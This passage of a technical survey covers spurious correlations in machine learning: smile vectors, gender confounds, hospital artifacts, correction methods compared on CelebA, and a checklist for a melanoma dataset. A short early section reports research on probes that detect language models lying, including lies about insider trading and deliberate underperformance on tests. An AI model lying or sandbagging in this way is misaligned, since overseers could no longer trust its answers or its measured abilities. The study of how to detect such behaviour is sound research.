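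They also found a measure that explained 98% of the differences in AUC when probes were tested on another dataset, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It compares the probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the other dataset, giving more weight to directions in which that dataset's vectors vary more. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. If the second probe is nearly always right on that data, any probe that correlates strongly with it must also do well, so the close fit partly follows from how the measure is defined. The measure also requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so developers can't use it to predict how a probe will do on a kind for which nobody has collected examples.

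*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) encounters the same problem. It trains probes on role-play scenarios and evaluates them on lies about insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests. When a search narrowed the representation to 8 to 15 directions, a probe trained on the role-play data did nearly as well as one trained on the new lies. The role-play examples therefore contained enough information to train a good probe, but the search used labels for the new lies to decide which directions to keep. Choosing directions by their weight in either probe was no better than using the whole representation.

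## What the cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, two attributes occurred together in the data, and a model or an analyst picked up both. The cases differ in where the correlation came from, where it did its damage and what helped:

| Case | Target | Confounding attribute | Source of the correlation | Where the contamination sat | How researchers noticed | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
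| Smile vector | Smile | Gender | Choice of photographs, real behaviour | Estimated direction | Edited faces changed gender | Balancing before averaging |
| Audits of face classifiers | Effect of one feature | Features that accompany it | Training and audit images | Generator, concept vectors, audit images | Side effects of edits, artificial artifacts | Human ratings of edits, analyzing all concepts together |
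| Hair colour | Blond hair | Gender | Few blond men in the photographs | Mainly the last layer | Accuracy by group | Group DRO, retraining the last layer on balanced images |
| Source tags and hospital marks | Horse, disease | Tag, hospital | Merging images from different sources | Classifier | Heatmaps, tests at other hospitals | Cropping, balancing the hospitals |
| Sentence pairs | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | Crowd workers' habits | Classifier | Guessing from one sentence alone | Rewriting premises (partly) |
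| Biographies | Occupation | Gender | The real workforce | Representation and classifier | Accuracy gaps between men and women | Switching off gender features and retraining |
| Truth probes | Truth | Negation, instructions, format | Researchers' choice of examples | Probe | Tests that set truth against the confounder | More varied training examples |

Overall accuracy on data with the same correlation would not have revealed any of these faults. Researchers found them by separating the two attributes, for example by counting mistakes on blond men or cutting the tag out of a horse photograph.

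### What decides which method can work

Balancing, Group DRO and concept erasure all require a label for the confounding attribute. Paired images, such as White's blurred and original photographs, don't need this label, but making them requires a way to change one attribute alone. *The Clever Hans Mirage* lists dependence on group labels among the field's main unsolved problems. In medicine, even deciding which groups to label may require an expert.

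Most corrections also need counterexamples, such as blond men. The more strongly two attributes are correlated, the harder it is to separate their effects on a representation. Suppose these effects are additive, and an analyst estimates both by linear regression. If the correlation between the attributes is r, then n examples determine the target attribute's own effect about as precisely as n(1 − r²) examples in which the attributes are uncorrelated. For smiling and gender in CelebA (r = −0.13), this is equivalent to losing less than 2% of the data. For blond hair and gender (r = −0.31), the loss is about 10%, so CelebA contains enough information to separate hair colour from gender. At a correlation of 0.96, the loss is 92%, and at 1 the regression cannot separate the two effects.

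The correction also depends on whether the confounder is a local mark or a diffuse trait. A developer can crop out a source tag, but gender or a hospital's equipment affects much of the image, so the correction has to change the training data or the representation.

Finally, some confounders carry real information about the target. Negation words affect what a sentence means, so balancing or rewriting the data is a better remedy than erasing them from the representation. A source tag, by contrast, can be removed without losing any information about horses.

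### Five methods on the same networks

Published scores are hard to compare because each paper uses its own networks, data and settings. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied five corrections to the same faulty networks. They used nine small image datasets, four of them from CelebA. In two of the CelebA datasets, the target was smiling and the confounder was the opacity of a watermark the researchers had added. In the other two, the target was blond hair and the confounder was gender.

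Each CelebA dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the "symmetric" versions, two of the four groups had only eight training images each, which gives a correlation of 0.96. In the "asymmetric" versions, only one group was that small; for blond hair, it was blond men.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO were the two established methods in the comparison. The other three came from research on explaining networks' decisions:

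- P-ClArC estimates a direction for the confounder and projects it out of the representation. Every image then gets the average value, along that direction, of images without the confounder.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output changes along it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the target really changed. If the network now answers "smiling" but only the watermark is different, the edited image joins the training set with the label "not smiling".

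P-ClArC and RR-ClArC compute the confounder's direction from images of a single class, such as smiling faces only, so that the direction does not also capture the target. CFKD mostly adds images to the groups that were nearly empty.

The table shows the average of the accuracies in the four groups, so that each group counts equally. The last column is the mean over all nine datasets:

| | Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, asymmetric | Blond, symmetric | Blond, asymmetric | All nine |
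|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.3% | 59.4% | 72.7% | 76.2% | 64.7% |
| DFR | 57.5% | 58.2% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 56.3% | 64.0% | 73.0% | 77.2% | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 65.9% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7% | 80.5% | 74.5% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 79.6% | 86.6% | 79.1% | 87.2% | 84.1% |

The watermark did more damage than gender, probably because it is easier to learn. In the symmetric version, the uncorrected network recognized smiles hardly better than chance.

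Group DRO did surprisingly badly on blond men, classifying 43.0% of them correctly in the asymmetric version, compared with 40.6% before the correction. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 88.9%, but they trained on 1,387 blond men instead of eight. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to networks that had already memorized their training images, so little training loss remained for it to reduce. DFR had the same problem, because it retrained the last layer on images that the network already classified perfectly. On a dataset of ovarian follicles with 93 images from each group for retraining, DFR raised the average from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. The ranking in the table therefore applies to very small groups and doesn't show that DFR and Group DRO are weak in general.

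CFKD also had help from a teacher network, trained on balanced data, that stood in for a human expert. The other four methods had the correct group labels but no access to what the teacher had learned from its extra training images. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. CFKD (67.9%) and RR-ClArC (66.1%) were practically tied on blond men, differing by three of 165 test images.

No method performed best on every dataset. One dataset contained tissue samples from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts. On the asymmetric version of this dataset, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited images but could not find the reason, partly because judging such images takes a specialist. DFR did best on this dataset, with an average accuracy of 81.8%.

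### Finding the groups and choosing the settings

Developers often lack group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method that had exposed the horse tag. It worked almost perfectly on artificial images where the confounder was background brightness. For blond hair, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender, and the researchers got no usable labels. SpRAy had trouble even with the watermark. In the symmetric dataset, it labelled 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six did. These groups may have been harder to separate because every face had a watermark of some opacity, whereas the horse tag was either present or absent. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers usually drew the clusters by hand.

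Choosing the settings was just as difficult, because the validation sets had only two images from each of the smallest groups, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric hair-colour data, projecting at the first layer scored best in validation, but projecting at the sixth would have scored best on the test set. This problem is worst for methods with many settings, because a longer search is more likely to find a network that gets both images right by luck.

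*The Clever Hans Mirage* collects other researchers' warnings about balancing and reports no experiments of its own. Repeating the examples of a small group, or giving them more weight, can lower worst-group accuracy late in training. In very large networks, dropping examples from the big groups has worked better than adding weight to the small ones. Memorization of the few repeated images would explain both findings. But dropping examples leaves less training data, because the smallest group limits the size of all the others.

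The survey also criticizes benchmarks for testing one known confounder at a time. A method can score well on such a benchmark while leaving a network's other shortcuts in place. Delzer and Bender's comparison has this limitation too, because each of their datasets has a single designated confounder.

### When two attributes always occur together

If the target and the confounder coincide in every example, the data can't be used to tell which of them a model has learned. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model produces the masculine "El doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a researcher who finds a neuron that causes the masculine form can't tell from those data whether it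 responds to doctors or to men. In the first case, the model infers gender from the profession, which may be an unwanted bias. In the second, it simply expresses the person's gender.

The model of White's latent space leads to the same result. In that model, a face's vector is b + S·s + M·m plus noise, where S stands for smiling and M for male. If S and M are equal in every photograph, this becomes b + S·(s + m) plus noise. The data determine the sum s + m, but any division of it between smile and gender fits equally well. Neither more photographs of the same kind nor a better algorithm would separate the two.

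The missing information has to come from outside the dataset. For the translation model, sentences about female doctors and male nurses would supply it. CFKD can work even when the small groups are empty, according to Delzer and Bender, because its teacher knows which attribute is the target. SHIFT likewise worked with only biographies of male professors and female nurses, because a person decided which features were about gender. It also depended on a language model trained on other text, in which gender and occupation are not perfectly correlated.

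This kind of outside knowledge can also have gaps. Lee and colleagues warn that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it. If gender and profession are strongly correlated in that text, one feature may represent both, and switching it off may have a different effect on text without the correlation. They cite a case in which a feature found in chat conversations, for refusing requests, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

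### What balancing leaves behind

Balancing makes one labelled attribute independent of the target, but other attributes can still link the two. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this on COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with objects, and imSitu, a collection labelled with actions. They dropped images until each label was about equally common with men and with women, then trained networks to predict the labels. Another classifier tried to guess the person's gender, either from the correct labels or from a network's scores for each label. Chance is 50%:

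| | Gender guessed from correct labels | Gender guessed from network's scores |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% |

Balancing removed almost all information about gender from the labels. In imSitu, it hardly changed how much the network's scores revealed.

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation. Suppose the photographs show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but the cooking scenes often include unlabelled children. A network may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. Since children appear with women more often than with men across all the images, the network will then predict "cooking" too often for women. Labelling the children and balancing the dataset for them would remove this link but not any others.

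Part of the gap between the two columns may exist simply because the correct labels are yes/no values while the network's scores are graded, and graded scores can carry more information about anything in the picture. This doesn't affect the comparison between the original and balanced rows of the second column, which is the better evidence that balancing did little in imSitu. But a score that reveals gender isn't necessarily wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes the leftover correlations cause.

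Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, which they used to keep a second classifier from predicting gender. They measured how much more the network revealed about gender than the correct labels would if enough random errors were added to match the network's accuracy. Adversarial training reduced this excess by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. It needs gender labels, but no labels for children or anything else that reveals gender.

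### When to keep a correlation

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond Invariance* that removing the correlation, as in the cases so far, can waste useful information. For example, a doctor interpreting a test result also considers how common the disease is among similar patients, because when a disease is rare, most positive results are false alarms, even with a good test.

The hospitals in the pneumonia study show how large the effect can be. Suppose an X-ray shows an unclear pattern that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, a patient with this pattern has a 61% probability of pneumonia. At the NIH, where the rate was 1.2%, the probability is 3.5%. A classifier that ignores the hospital has to give both patients the same probability, so it will be badly wrong about at least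 one of them. Relying on the hospital avoids this error at Mount Sinai and the NIH, but it may cause errors at a third hospital.

Sun and colleagues therefore keep the correlation and update it wherever the model is used. Let y be the target, z the confounder and x the image. The method has two steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original data to predict y and z together, and count how common each combination is there.
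2. Estimate how common each combination is in the new place, from images without labels. Start with the old frequencies, compute the probability of each combination for every new image, average these to get new frequencies, and repeat until they settle.

The corrected prediction is

p_new(y, z | x) ∝ p_old(y, z | x) · p_new(y, z) / p_old(y, z)

The division removes the old correlation and the multiplication puts in the new one. Adding up over z gives the probability of the target.

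They tested this on coloured digits and on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, while varying the correlation in the test data. Ordinary models got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value. Models trained to ignore the confounder performed about equally well at every correlation. The adapted models outperformed these, especially when the correlation was strong in either direction, because the confounder was then most informative.

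Sun and colleagues still use balancing during training. They adjust the classifier's objective as if all combinations of target and confounder were equally common, so that it learns real signs of the target, and they restore the correlation afterwards. The method also needs labels for the confounder in the training data, and it assumes that images with the same target and confounder look alike in both places, which would not be true if one of them had a new scanner.

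This is an argument about prediction. A smile vector is supposed to change only the smile, so any gender in it is an error, even if women smile more than men everywhere. Likewise, an audit that measures the effect of one feature is wrong if it includes the effects of others. A truth probe can't depend on a correlation between truth and some other feature, because it has to work on lies that break the correlation. Even for prediction, a better score may not justify using the confounder. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some standards of equal treatment forbid using it, and those standards could apply to software that sorts job candidates by their biographies.

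### Checking a new dataset

Suppose a developer has 10,000 photographs of moles and wants to train a network to recognize melanoma. Some of the photographs include a ruler. The place to start is a cross-table of the labels (the numbers here are invented):

| | Ruler | No ruler | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| All | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

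Rulers appear in 60% of the melanoma pictures and 10% of the others. Ranking the pictures by the ruler alone would give an AUC of 0.75, so a network with an AUC of 0.80 may have learned little about moles. The correlation is 0.42, which costs about 18% of the data by the formula above. No group is empty, so balancing is possible. The developer can then continue as follows:

1. Relabel a sample from each group. Small groups are sensitive to mistakes in large ones. If the annotators overlooked one ruler in ten among the melanomas, about 67 of the 400 melanoma pictures "without a ruler" actually have one.
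2. Look for confounders that have no label. Cover the moles and see whether a classifier can still predict melanoma from the surrounding skin. Train another to recognize the clinic, and cluster the heatmaps of a trial network. Add whatever turns up to the cross-table. If all the melanomas came from one clinic, collect more pictures before going on.
3. Set aside test pictures from every group, and keep at least one whole clinic out of training. *The Clever Hans Mirage* cites this kind of split as a way to reduce the influence of sites in medical data. With 100 test pictures in a group, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, and with 400 it has one of about four. Here the smallest group has only 400 pictures in all, so 100 may be as many as the developer can spare.
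4. Train an ordinary network and count its mistakes in each group. Then change the ruler alone, by pasting it into pictures of benign moles and cropping it out of others, and measure how much the scores move.
5. Decide whether the correlation should count. If doctors place a ruler beside moles that worry them, it does predict melanoma, and it may do so at other clinics too. But a network that uses it partly repeats the doctor's own suspicion, which is no help to a doctor who wants a second opinion.
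6. Choose a correction that fits the confounder. Rulers are local, so the developer can crop them out or paste them in until they are equally common with and without melanoma. A colour tint from one clinic's camera covers the whole picture and calls for balancing the clinics or retraining the last layer.
7. Repeat the tests on the corrected network, including the tests for confounders that the correction did not address. A network that can no longer use rulers may rely more on ink marks.
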